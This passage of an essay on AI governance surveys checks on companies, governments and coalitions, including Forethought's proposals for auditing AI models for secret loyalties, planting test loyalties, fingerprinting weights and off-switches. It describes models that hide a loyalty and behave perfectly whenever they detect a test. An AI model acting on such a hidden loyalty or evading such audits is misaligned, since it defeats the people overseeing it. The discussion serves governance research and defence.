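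He prefers the approach of Elinor Ostrom, a political economist who studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that local users had managed for generations. In the arrangements that lasted, the people who used the resource made the rules and monitored one another as they worked. They also had several ways of enforcing the rules, so the system survived when one failed. Larger bodies dealt with problems that local groups could not solve, a structure Ostrom called "nested enterprises". Around Valencia in Spain, associations of farmers share out the water in each canal, and a court that has met every Thursday for at least five centuries settles their disputes.

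Chalmers would give most decisions about AI to bodies that already know a particular field. A medical licensing board could refuse to certify a practice that relied on unsafe tools, and an insurer could charge a clinic more for ignoring professional advice. A public buyer could reject products that fell short of a professional standard. A developer would then have to satisfy many bodies, which is harder than capturing one regulator. Governments, alone or together, would handle the security of model weights and set thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

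These bodies would make it harder for a company to get its way in hospitals or schools, but Chalmers concedes that they can't undo the concentration among frontier developers. They would also do little to stop a secret police force, which doesn't need a medical board's approval. Ostrom's examples differ from AI in two other ways. Farmers can see when a neighbour takes too much water, while a developer can train a model in secret. And as a commenter on the essay points out, people who share a resource want to preserve it, but taxi drivers might declare a self-driving car unsafe to protect their jobs.

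Governments would have the most influence over the most important models. A government that set the threshold for dangerous capabilities would decide which developers could publish their weights, and it could use that power to protect a favoured company or keep strong models from its critics. Independent developers could resist such abuse only if they had a way to refuse the government, such as a court that would hear their case or another country that would host them.

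## The case for companies and governments limiting each other

A developer that can refuse a government's demands protects citizens only if someone can also refuse the developer's. Amodei thinks neither companies nor governments should have sole control of highly capable AI. In his June 2026 essay, he points out that companies have captured states before, citing the East India Company and the American Gilded Age. He also lists laws that the United States built up over centuries to restrain the state, such as the Fourth Amendment's limits on searches and the Posse Comitatus Act's restrictions on using the army at home. He worries that AI could suddenly give someone enormous power while bypassing such oversight.

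Forethought reaches a similar position in its study of coups. It recommends contracts that leave both the company and the government with real bargaining power, including a veto over especially dangerous projects. A government can pass laws and send inspectors, while a company controls how it trains its models and knows what they can do. If each uses its advantages to resist the other's abuses, neither has to be especially trustworthy. However, the two could also join forces against everyone else.

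Amodei runs a frontier developer, so he has reasons to want limits that his own company can accept. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), a critique of essays by AI company leaders, notes that his 2024 essay left out competitors, revenue and obligations to investors. It argues that every risk he acknowledged became "a speed bump rather than a stop sign". His 2026 essay does propose letting the government block a model's release, but Anthropic wrote the accompanying legislative proposal and intends to spend heavily to promote it. Stigler's theory of regulation raises the question of whether costly testing would keep competitors out. Amodei's threshold would exempt small developers, but a newcomer close to the frontier would have to pay for the same tests as Anthropic with much less revenue.

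### Restraining companies

Amodei bases his testing proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies American aircraft. Outside testers would examine any AI model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. They would check for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. If the risk was unacceptable, the government could block the model's release or reverse it. The testers could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

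The blocking power would cover only those four dangers and would include protections against political favouritism. If a company angered the president by refusing a surveillance contract, officials could not easily punish it by holding back its next model. But none of the four categories directly covers a model that helps its owner, or a president, seize power. Testing before release also does little about models that a company keeps to itself. Forethought wants companies to disclose what their internal models can do, who uses them and with how much computing power, because an executive could use such a model to build secret loyalties into the next one.

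Testers can examine a company's models without learning much about how its leaders make decisions. Amodei therefore wants AI companies to have more separation of powers than private firms usually do, and cites Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission. When Anthropic described the trust in 2023, the trustees had no financial stake in the company and were due to gradually gain the power to choose a majority of its directors.

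Under that design, if Anthropic's chief executive wanted to sell a president an AI system that ignored court orders, the trustees could not cancel the sale themselves. If they learned of it in time and already chose most of the directors, they could replace those who supported it, and the new board could dismiss the chief executive. But the 2023 rules also let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the arrangement without the trustees' consent, so the trust would be a weaker check on shareholders acting together than on an executive.

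Forethought adds that employees should keep some influence over AI development even after AI could replace them, and that a company's own AI systems should not help executives escape the board's oversight. Both proposals are meant to preserve the internal resistance that a company would lose if it automated its management.

**Audits for secret loyalties** would need much deeper access than ordinary product testing. A model with a hidden loyalty might behave perfectly whenever it detected a test, so Forethought wants auditors to see its inner workings and training data. Ideally, they would also see the code used to train the model and generate the data, along with its full change history. A separate team would test the audits by trying to plant a loyalty and checking whether the auditors caught it.

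Companies can also make loyalties harder to insert. Different teams could control different stages of development, and several people could review each piece of code. After training, the company could calculate a fingerprint of the model, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the parameters. It could then store copies of the fingerprint in several safe places. If the version in a police robot later gave a different fingerprint, inspectors would know that someone had tampered with it. The fingerprint would not reveal a loyalty that was already there when the company calculated it, so auditors would still have to examine the training.

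Forethought wants researchers to share their detection techniques and companies to share their best AI research systems, to help auditors keep up with the companies they inspect. A company that refused outsiders full access could let an internal team do the deeper checks, but that team would work for the people it was investigating.

How widely a company should share a new AI capability depends on what the capability does. Forethought would make AI that helps with political strategy public wherever possible, because it would be hard to use for mass killing and an advantage held by one party could be dangerous. If the company had to restrict such a system, it should give its board, many of its employees, auditors and representatives of all political parties the same access as its executives and the head of state. AI that can break into computers should go first to people who secure critical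 systems, under close monitoring. Few people should have AI that designs weapons, and several government bodies should oversee it. Sharing a model doesn't give others the computing power to run it, so Forethought also recommends rules against misuse when computing power is highly concentrated.

### Restraining governments

Amodei makes four proposals to limit what governments can do with AI at home. Two concern fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human involvement. He accepts them for defence against foreign enemies but wants to ban their use against Americans, including by the police. Wherever governments use them, he wants the weapons to be subject to courts, legislation and senior human overseers instead of blindly following orders. A court or legal review panel could hold an off-switch, or developers could train the weapons to respond to legitimate authority.

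Forethought suggests, more tentatively, that governments could use only human soldiers in any armed response to a domestic revolt. This would restore a check that automation removes. But officials might get around a ban on fully autonomous weapons by having a person approve each attack with a click. They could also convert machines built for another purpose, so Forethought argues that the rules should cover anything that could quickly become a weapon, including a factory that makes delivery drones.

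The army could also divide command of its robots. In one of Forethought's designs, junior officers each control a small group of robots, so a general who wants to use thousands of them needs many people to agree. In another, the robots can act as one large force, but several officials have to approve their orders, and a court may veto them. Divided command makes a coup harder but could slow the army's response to an attack, which gives a government under threat a reason to drop it.

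An off-switch should work without relying on the AI's judgement. Forethought wants a hard-coded mechanism that people can operate remotely, because a disloyal system might ignore an instruction to stop. But a foreign power that stole the switch's codes could disable the army during an invasion, and a judge who held them alone would have considerable power over an elected government.

Amodei would also close the loophole that lets the US government buy Americans' personal data without a warrant. If Congress closed it, an agency could no longer buy data showing everyone in a city who had visited a clinic or a political party's office. The agency would still have records that the government collects itself, such as tax returns and street camera footage, so the proposal would also need limits on how agencies combine their own records.

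Under Amodei's last proposal, anyone facing a fine, a prosecution or some other adverse action by the state would have a right to AI at least as capable as the AI the government may use in that action. Amodei suggests basing this right on existing law, perhaps as an extension of the right to a lawyer in criminal cases. If a tax authority used an advanced model to find errors in a café owner's accounts, for example, the owner could use an equally good model to check the findings and prepare an appeal. The owner would also need enough computing time to use the model, and a tribunal willing to hear the appeal.

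Forethought wants governments to buy military AI from several suppliers so that no single company can control the army through a secret loyalty. If a state had 10,000 armed robots and 2,000 could hold the capital, four equal suppliers would build 2,500 each, and any one of them could carry out a coup. The state would need at least six suppliers to keep each below 2,000. Even then, one secret loyalty could reach all 10,000 robots if every supplier used the same developer's AI to design them, so the suppliers would also need to use AI from several developers.

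A government that buys from several companies also makes each company's refusal to allow a use less effective, as in Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War. Forethought is right that a government can't change a contract's terms on its own, but it can let the contract expire and sign a more permissive one. A law banning the use would prevent this by binding every supplier. The protection would then depend on the legislature and not only on companies.

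### Limits built into AI systems

Developers can also train AI to refuse unlawful orders. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to AI agents, which they define as systems that can do anything an expert can do at a computer. They argue that agents in high-stakes settings such as government should be loyal to the people they work for only within the law. They call agents without this restriction "AI henchmen" and warn that a government staffed largely by AI henchmen would be much more prone to tyranny.

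The law usually deals with a harmful product by making its owner pay for the damage. O'Keefe and colleagues support this but think it is too weak for government, because legal immunity often protects officials and the state from lawsuits. They want the law to impose duties on AI agents themselves and to require developers to design agents that meet them. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, a critical evaluation of the proposal, Hernandez Delgado (2025) describes this as giving AI legal duties without the full rights of a legal person.

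Earlier writers on law-following AI generally imagined that programmers would translate a few laws into computer code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer necessary because current AI can read statutes and court decisions with some reliability. Future agents could look up the relevant law, notice when it changes and consult a lawyer about hard cases. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, want governments to verify that agents will obey the law, even when told to break it, before giving them any official power. More than forty scholars discussed the idea in August 2025, but the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) does not claim they reached a consensus.

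O'Keefe and colleagues argue that aligning AI with the law is more legitimate than aligning it with a set of values. The public can elect people to change a law it dislikes, but it has no vote on a company's ethics. But a government may pass oppressive laws. Today, an AI agent that followed the law perfectly would help a government agency analyse location records the agency had bought, because the purchase is legal. Forethought notes that inserting a secret loyalty into an AI system may also be legal, so developers would have to prohibit it separately.

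Some developers have written rules for their AI systems that go beyond the law. These documents, often called model specifications, describe how a system should behave, and developers use them in training. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, prohibits Claude from ever helping a person or group seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, the military or the economy. It also directs Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. OpenAI's Model Spec, as of December 2025, ruled out using its models for persecution or mass surveillance, or to erode participation in civic life.

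Each company writes its own document and can change it without a public or legislative vote. These documents may not cover every model. Anthropic wrote its constitution for the general versions of Claude and acknowledged that some specialised models don't fully fit it. An army or a police force would be a likely customer for a specialised model. Forethought wants companies to show users the rules for any model they use. For the most sensitive models, it wants companies to show the public at least an edited version and give the full text to several outside bodies. A government could also write the rules into its contract, so that the company would need the government's agreement to change them.

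Someone also has to decide what the rules mean. If a model may help police disperse a riot but not a peaceful protest, it is unclear whether it may help when one person in a crowd of thousands has broken a window. Forethought considers three ways to settle such cases. One is to train the model to follow the intentions of whoever wrote the rule, but the writers might have intentions that nobody else could find in the text. Another is to have the model follow the judgement of a committee, as people follow a court's interpretation of a law. But while a human army would ignore a supreme court that suddenly claimed the right to rule the country, an army of AI systems trained to defer to the court might obey it.

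The third possibility is to let the model interpret the text itself, which could give power to anyone who found a loophole. Forethought doesn't choose among the three. It recommends testing models on an enormous number of difficult cases, including absurd ones, and looking for principles that rarely lead to disaster. This is sensible, but it leaves the company to decide which results are acceptable unless outsiders join the testing.

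### Two theories of balance

These safeguards leave open how strong companies and governments should be relative to each other. A state too weak to inspect a data centre or enforce a court order could not protect anyone from a powerful developer. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson describe liberty as a narrow corridor between a state that is too weak (an "absent Leviathan") and one that is too strong (a "despotic Leviathan"). A country stays in the corridor only if its people get better at resisting the state as the state becomes more capable.

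*Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) traces this balance through several countries' histories. The United Kingdom stays inside the corridor as state and society grow stronger together. China leaves it after 1949 and Iran after 1979, when the state comes to dominate society. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, both state and society end up weak. The scores come from language models and are better as illustrations than as measurements. For example, the account of the Congo places Mobutu's rule before independence in 1960, but he took power in 1965.

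In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) argue that advanced AI could push a country out of the corridor on either side. A government can regulate only what it can measure, and AI would let it measure far more, including what individuals do each day. But if AI spread widely, private groups could use thousands of AI agents to become better organised than any ministry, and people might stop treating the state as the legitimate authority.

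Bullock and colleagues think free institutions do not sustain themselves. They cite research that factory employment made mass protest more likely and harder to suppress, and note that democracies adapted by introducing social security and formal collective bargaining. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Future Proofing Governance in the Age of AGI*, a summary by one of the three, compares a democracy to a tightrope walker and new technology to gusts of wind. Computers, for instance, helped governments watch people and gave people new tools to undermine governments.

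The corridor has only two sides, state and society, so it puts an AI company on the same side as the citizens it might exploit. If a developer grew strong enough to defy the state, the country would move towards the absent Leviathan, but citizens would not necessarily be freer. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) avoids this problem by separating the people, the state, enterprises and AI. It then considers five kinds of power each could hold: economic power, control of information, control of the stories people believe, recognised authority and physical force.

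The four-way model makes it easier to see how a remedy shifts power. If a government took over a developer, the corridor would show a stronger state. The four-way model would show that enterprises had lost economic power over the state, and that the state had gained power over the people through control of information and perhaps physical force. But the model doesn't distinguish good checks from bad ones. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues, for example, list regulatory capture among the ways enterprises can check the state.

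Their most controversial step is counting AI as an actor. They mean that institutions increasingly have to adjust to its decisions and can't easily bypass it, not that it is conscious or deserves rights. They cite a British welfare system that wrongly flagged around 200,000 legitimate claims as possible fraud. Claimants had no meaningful way to contest the result, because frontline staff also relied on the system. But officials had chosen to install it, and they later paused parts of it under public criticism. Treating the system as a separate actor could make it easier for those officials to avoid blame. Counting AI separately also fits the three dangers poorly, since a police robot that obeys a president adds to the president's power rather than acting as a fourth force.

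Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues take their remedy from James Madison, who helped design the US Constitution so that institutions would restrain one another. They would give some powers to many bodies and others to a central authority. Local communities could veto the use of an AI system, and the system's authority to make decisions would expire unless renewed. A central oversight body could demand documents, and the law could ban AI from deciding matters such as criminal sentences and asylum claims. They liken the result to the narrow corridor. They also warn of "governance theater", in which committees multiply but nobody makes decisions. Their analysis covers only liberal democracies with market economies.

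Neither theory offers a reliable way to tell how close a country is to losing its balance. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues suggest tracking market concentration, public trust and whether accountability mechanisms work. These measures might detect a shift over several years, but they would probably miss a president who gained control of an automated police force in a week.

### An unlawful order to an automated police force

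A hypothetical country has replaced most of its police officers with 10,000 robots from six suppliers. A week before an election, the president orders the robots to detain 300 people who are organising a protest march. The law requires a warrant for each arrest, and no court has issued any. The table lists the safeguards roughly in the order they would apply.

| Safeguard | What should happen | How it could fail |
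|---|---|---|
| Divided command | Other officials refuse to approve the order | The president appointed all of them |
| Law-following AI | The robots find no warrants and refuse to make the arrests | Someone has forged the warrants or retrained the robots |
| Automatic alert | The system notifies a court and members of every party | The government cuts the connection, or nobody responds |
| Company's contract | The developer withdraws its service | The robots run on government computers, or the company fears retaliation |
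| Several suppliers | Robots from other companies refuse to join in | The robots from one supplier are enough to arrest 300 people |
| Court's off-switch | A judge shuts the robots down | The arrests are over before the judge learns of them |
| Equal AI help | Each prisoner gets legal advice as good as the government's | The robots guarding the prison ignore a release order |

The robots' refusal should stop this order before anyone is arrested, even if every official has approved it. Amodei's ban would act earlier still by keeping fully autonomous weapons out of the police force, although it might not cover unarmed robots. Buying from several suppliers protects much less against this order than against a coup. Six equal suppliers would each provide about 1,667 robots, which is too few to hold the capital in the earlier example but more than five for each organiser.

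A careful president would avoid giving such an obviously illegal order. The president could instead tell one group of robots to set up traffic checkpoints near the organisers' homes, another to check identities, and a third to hold anyone with an unpaid fine. Each instruction might be lawful. Forethought acknowledges that some misuse becomes visible only across many separate requests, and recommends that people review records of how officials use AI over time. The reviewers would need the authority to act on what they found. Bullock and colleagues describe a tax department whose AI identified fraudulent firms. Inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist, but the department followed up slowly and inconsistently because it had no clear process for doing so.

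The president might also persuade the legislature to allow arrests without a warrant until the election. Robots that only followed the law would then carry out the order. Robots with a rule like the one in Anthropic's constitution might still refuse, if they judged that the president was using the new law to hold on to power illegitimately. Their refusal could save the election, but a private company's rules would then have overridden an elected legislature. People who worry most about oppression will tend to want the robots to refuse, while those who worry most about corporate capture will tend to want them to obey and leave the courts to strike down the law.

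Multiple safeguards help only if they don't all fail for the same reason. Suppose a country relies on four safeguards to stop its president from making unlawful arrests, and each has a 20% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all four fail is only 0.16%. But if there is also a 10% chance that the president has disabled all of them in advance, the chance that the arrests go ahead rises to about 10.1%. Adding a fifth safeguard that the president can also disable would barely reduce that risk. Giving control of one of the existing four to someone the president cannot dismiss would help more.

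Forethought accepts that a determined leader could remove many safeguards, but argues that having them would still reduce the risk. Some leaders would seize power only if it were easy, and others would meet resistance from people who stood to lose influence. In Weingast's terms, each removal could also be a breach that citizens recognise together. A president who had to replace a court, cancel an audit and retrain thousands of robots before making the first arrest would give citizens several chances to react. They could react only to changes they knew about, so a court or legislature would need its own copy of the robots' fingerprints and the right to check them without the president's permission.

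## The case for a leading coalition of democracies

A country could restrain its president and its AI companies perfectly and still lose its freedom to a foreign government with better AI. Amodei therefore wants democracies to lead the world in AI as a group. They would share the technology among themselves and deny their opponents the inputs needed to build it until they accepted the group's terms. He gave most of his reasons in January 2026 and described the coalition that June.

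### Why democracies would need to lead

In the June essay, Amodei imagines a data centre that does the work of 100 million geniuses. A government could put 10 million each on military strategy, making drones, weapons research and intelligence, and have 60 million left for science and industry. He concludes that AI is likely to become the dominant source of military and economic power. The government would still need factories and raw materials to build what the geniuses designed, so a lead in AI might turn into military power more slowly than he expects.

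*The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei's January essay, argues that autocracies would use this power for repression that would be extremely hard to end, because they would no longer depend on people who might refuse cruel orders. A government could have armed drones follow every citizen. It could also analyse enough private conversations to list everyone who disagreed with it, including people who had never said so openly. If such a government also used AI to conquer other countries, the result could be a "global totalitarian dictatorship".

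Amodei considers the Chinese Communist Party the most serious threat, because China combines advanced AI with an autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state. He ranks democracies with advanced AI second, ahead of both AI companies and other undemocratic countries that host large data centres. He compares democracies to an immune system, which protects the body but can also attack it.

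He gives several reasons why a balance of power would not be enough. An intelligence explosion could turn a small lead into one that nobody could overcome. Even a stable balance would leave autocrats free to oppress their citizens, who would have no powerful AI of their own. He also doubts that nuclear weapons would deter an attacker. A government might be unwilling to start a nuclear war over a drone swarm, and propaganda could bring a country under foreign control without any obvious moment to retaliate.

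Amodei also thinks a lead would give democracies time to be careful. In January he wrote that if democracies simply slowed down, autocracies would carry on. He wanted to hold autocracies back for a few years by refusing to sell them chips and chipmaking machines, so that democracies could take more care and still win. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, called access to these products the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. The plan depends on the controls working and on China not attacking before it falls too far behind, a danger Amadori raises in *Alex Amadori's Shortform*.

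### The terms of membership

The June essay proposes several kinds of cooperation. One of them, joint economic support if AI causes widespread job losses, has little direct bearing on the three dangers. The table shows how the others could reduce those dangers, and what each would require of governments even when they could do less without consequence.

| What members would do | Danger it could reduce | Restraint it would require |
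|---|---|---|
| Share chips and chipmaking machines, and deny them to adversaries | International domination by an opponent | Members that control a scarce part must not use it to coerce the others |
| Adopt compatible safety rules for developers | Corporate capture, because a developer could not escape testing by moving to another member | Governments must not go easy on their own companies |
| Spread AI's benefits, for example by aligning the approval of new drugs | International domination, if the benefits make weaker countries less dependent | Leading members must offer others good terms |
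| Defend one another with drones, cyberdefences and shared intelligence | International domination by an opponent | The strongest member must protect allies that disagree with it |
| Reject AI-powered repression | State oppression | Each government must obey limits on its own power |

To meet the last condition, members would need safeguards similar to those Amodei proposes for the United States, such as the ban on using fully autonomous weapons at home. In his January essay, he proposes the more general rule that democracies should use AI for national defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries".

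Under this rule, Amodei considers domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda entirely illegitimate. He gives the example of a government that records every conversation in public places. This would probably not violate the US Constitution. Until now nobody could have sorted through so many recordings, but with AI the government could use them to estimate most citizens' loyalty. He would support new laws against such abuses, and perhaps a constitutional amendment.

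The rule gives less guidance on autonomous weapons and military strategy, because a drone army that defends a democracy may look much like one that defends a dictatorship. Amodei mainly fears that a handful of people could run such an army without anyone else's cooperation, and he suggests oversight from outside the executive. He also wants an international taboo on the worst uses of AI, some of which he thinks should count as crimes against humanity.

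The coalition would start with democracies that share values, and later admit other countries willing to meet its standards. Ideally, the whole world would join. Each member would keep full authority over its own affairs. This would protect a small member from the leader, but it would also make it hard to punish a member for oppressing its people. The essay doesn't propose a court to judge whether a member has broken the rules, or a procedure for expelling one that has.

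### A leading member that turns repressive

If a small member used AI to hunt down opposition politicians, the others could stop selling it chips and models. It would be harder for them to punish the leading member for doing the same, because they would still need its models and its army.

The other members would have some leverage, since the most advanced chipmaking machines come from the Netherlands and much of the memory from South Korea. But an embargo would stop only new chips and leave the old ones running. Suppose the leader owns 70 units of computing power, the other members own 30, and the world's factories make 30 more each year. Even if the others kept every new chip, they would need 16 months to catch up, which is enough time for a president to replace the police force and cancel an election.

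The example also assumes that the others could make chips without American designs and would all stay united. But the leader could offer to keep protecting one member if that member kept trading with it, much as Weingast's ruler wins over the merchants by robbing only the farmers.

Members could improve their chances of restraining the leading country by agreeing in advance on what counts as a breach. For example, a treaty could require them to suspend chip shipments to any member that an independent court found was using AI for mass surveillance of its own people. No government would then have to decide alone whether to confront the leading country. However, that country would have the least reason to sign, and the treaty would achieve little without its signature. In the coalition Amodei describes, the main protection against repression by the leading country would be its own courts, voters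 and companies.

### Countries that depend on the coalition

Amodei wants to make joining the coalition increasingly attractive and staying out increasingly unattractive. This could pressure governments to accept his safeguards, but it could also help members extract other concessions. If a country's hospitals and banks relied on the coalition's AI, members could ask that country for mining rights or a change of vote at the United Nations.

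Whether the country could refuse would depend on its alternatives. Suppose the coalition's AI is worth 100 a year to the country and the best Chinese open-weight model is worth 80. The coalition can demand concessions worth up to 20 before the country does better by switching. If the chip embargo reduces the value of the Chinese model to 30, the coalition can demand up to 70. The embargo, meant to prevent Chinese domination, would therefore make it easier for the coalition to dominate other countries. A right to join on published terms would limit such demands, but only if members could not change the terms or refuse a country that met them.

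Some countries are trying to work with both the US and China. According to Business Standard's *As US and China form AI blocs, countries increasingly torn between them*, Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, the US-led supply-chain group, in June 2026 and three weeks later became a founding member of China's World AI Cooperation Organisation. Kazakhstan has an investment deal worth up to $10 billion that involves Nvidia, and it received a record $2.8 billion in Chinese investment in 2025. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks competition between the two blocs gives such "swing countries" some power. But the US State Department has said that countries can't be trusted partners in Pax Silica while they support a competing vision.

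Even America's allies can't count on access to American models. Within days of Amodei's June essay, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from two of its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and to comply, the company had to disable both models for all customers. SAIL Media's introduction to Schneider's *Emergency Pod* (2026) highlighted the complaint that Canadians could not use the models while loopholes let the chips behind them go to China.

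Commercial pressure might limit such orders. The policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted by Willison (2026), points out that American investment in data centres assumes a global market for AI services. Companies that need foreign customers will lobby against cutting them off. But a small country accounts for little of that revenue, so commercial pressure would protect it less than it would protect Japan or the European Union.

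Middle powers, countries with substantial resources but far less than the United States or China, could bargain better together. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that none can match the two leaders alone, but that together they can keep a meaningful choice of technology. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) reports that Norway and Finland have already led a group of 20 countries and the EU that called for controls on frontier models. The signatories included democracies such as Canada and Australia, but also Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, which Chatham House classes as non-democracies. Their shared interest in not depending on a superpower seems to have mattered more than their form of government.

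Europeans disagree about whether to seek better terms from American developers or to avoid relying on them. The analyst Anton Leicht sees an opportunity in combining Europe's industrial data and expertise with American models. Caffarra (2026), in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, replies that this would lead to further capture. Who is right depends partly on what Europe keeps under its own control. A factory can bargain with its supplier if it can run its machines on another model, but it has much less room to do so once it has handed over its data and redesigned its production around a single model.

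### Objections from China and from Zvi Mowshowitz

In September 2026 Amodei published another essay, this time arguing for a slower pace of AI development. He asked Washington to keep chips from China. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also asked it to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad. He wrote that slowing AI worldwide would "require cooperation with China". According to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson accused him of fearmongering and said that confrontation would disrupt global governance.

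In *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a reader's letter to a Singapore newspaper, Falcucci considers it unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after such hostile descriptions. He cites a study in which negative portrayals of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against a common threat, though he notes that it did not test political leaders. Supporters of the coalition can reply that China has more reason to negotiate if doing so might get it access to chips. That incentive would depend on a credible offer to lift the controls, and if China had to stop being an autocracy to qualify, its leaders would probably see the offer as a demand for surrender.

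Two Chinese scholars, Yao Xu and Guo Borui, object that Amodei would ban fully autonomous weapons only at home. In Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), they argue that a policy truly aimed at human safety would apply everywhere. They also see the coalition as an attempt to align Anthropic with American strategy, which conflicts with the company's need for customers around the world. Amodei replies that a country such as Ukraine may need autonomous weapons to resist invasion. He wants courts and legislatures to oversee the weapons, but these would belong to the country that owned them. They might stop a president from attacking citizens and still approve an attack on a weaker state.

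*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* argues that the coalition should choose its opponents by whether they are aggressive, not whether they are autocratic, because a government can oppress its own people without threatening anyone else. Amodei could answer that repression matters wherever it happens, and that a peaceful autocracy could become aggressive once it had a decisive advantage. However, he also wants the coalition to limit abuses inside autocracies and to help democracies' intelligence services weaken autocracies from within. If the coalition became strong enough to do this despite any resistance, it would have the power that defines international domination, even if many of the people it freed were grateful.

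The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that democracies should not sell advanced chips to China. But in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, he argues that the country most likely to use AI to impose its will on others is presumably the United States. Amodei could accept this and still prefer an American lead, because American voters can remove a president while Chinese citizens cannot remove the Communist Party. That is a good reason for Americans to prefer it, but it only partly reassures a country that depends on the United States, because that country's citizens cannot vote in American elections and American voters may approve of policies that harm them.

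Zvi also expects the foundations of democracy to stop working by default once states no longer need their people. Amodei shares this worry, and his proposed safeguards would use law to replace some of the leverage that citizens would lose. But those safeguards would have to survive in every leading member for as long as the coalition kept its advantage. Members would therefore need to check one another's institutions regularly, not only when a country joins, or they might share their best chips and weapons with a government that was no longer democratic.

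## The case for international institutions or a halt

Amodei's coalition would depend on its leading member to restrain itself. An international institution could give other countries a formal say over advanced AI, and a treaty could ban everyone from building the most powerful systems. Either arrangement would have to bind the United States and China, which have the most to give up.

In October 2026 Sam Altman described three ways the race to superintelligence (AI far smarter than people at every mental task) could end. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*, the original report, says he told employees about them, though some outlets, including the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, call his remarks a memorandum.

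Sam Altman described three possible outcomes of AI development, according to The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals*. In the first, a global authority audits AI systems before release, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear facilities. In the second, the leading developers merge or supply models to participating countries through a joint laboratory like CERN, the European centre for particle physics. Altman called this the "Demis plan", after Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. In the third, one developer builds AI that improves itself, becomes overwhelmingly rich and uses its power to "melt everyone else's GPUs", the chips its rivals need. Altman reportedly favours the global authority and called the third outcome "terrible".

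Altman named the third outcome the "Eliezer plan" after Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety theorist who has used the destruction of GPUs as an example of how a responsible actor might stop reckless ones. But in 2023 Yudkowsky called for a halt to frontier development, which is not one of the three outcomes. Inc. Russia reports that Altman complained of a lack of workable proposals for a speed limit and said OpenAI must not fall behind its rivals for now. The company plans to choose a position within a year.

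Altman had proposed a global authority before. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which he wrote with Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, also suggested a joint project backed by major governments, or an agreed limit on how much AI could improve each year. It rejected a halt because stopping everyone would take something like a global surveillance regime, which might fail anyway. By November 2026 Altman and Brockman were writing that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control of the future. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the two want developers to agree on limits and prove that safeguards are in place before passing each one. But they don't say who would check, or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

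### Five designs

Three papers set out detailed proposals. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a joint project modelled on Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. Forethought defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes letting people and governments around the world buy shares in the company developing AGI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, present a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers superintelligence likely to kill everyone if developers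 build it with present methods.

| Design | Members | Who decides | Main power | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority like the IAEA | States that join | A board of member states | Inspects frontier developers | Reports breaches to the UN Security Council |
| Laboratory like CERN | States that pay for it | A council with one vote per state | Builds AI for its members | Members can withhold money or access |
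| Intelsat for AGI | Nine founding states, then others that buy in | States, in proportion to their shares | Builds the only frontier AI | Cuts off AI trade with states that train rival models |
| Open Global Investment | Investors in any country | Shareholders, within the host government's laws | Builds and sells AI | Courts, and foreign states' power to seize local data centres |
| Ban on superintelligence | The United States and China, then as many others as possible | A council that begins with those two | Stops large training runs and some research | Sanctions, then disruption of the forbidden project |

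The entries for the first two designs extend the existing organisations' arrangements to AI, since OpenAI's proposal leaves out membership and voting.

### An inspecting authority

The international authority proposed by OpenAI would cover any project above a set level of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits and restrict how widely a developer deployed a model. It would not cover smaller companies and open-source projects. If a developer finished a model that could design dangerous viruses, the authority could delay its release, even if the developer moved to another member country.

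An international AI authority would have trouble enforcing its rules against a powerful state. The IAEA's 35-member board can find that a country has broken its obligations, but the agency has no force of its own. It reports the case to the UN Security Council, where the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto a response. An AI authority built the same way could discipline a small country, but it would struggle to discipline the United States or China, the two countries that lead in AI.

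OpenAI would confine the authority to existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival, and let each country decide questions such as what an AI may say. This would make it easier for governments that disagree about free speech to join. But it would do almost nothing to prevent state oppression, because a government could use a thoroughly tested model to identify protesters without breaking any of the authority's rules.

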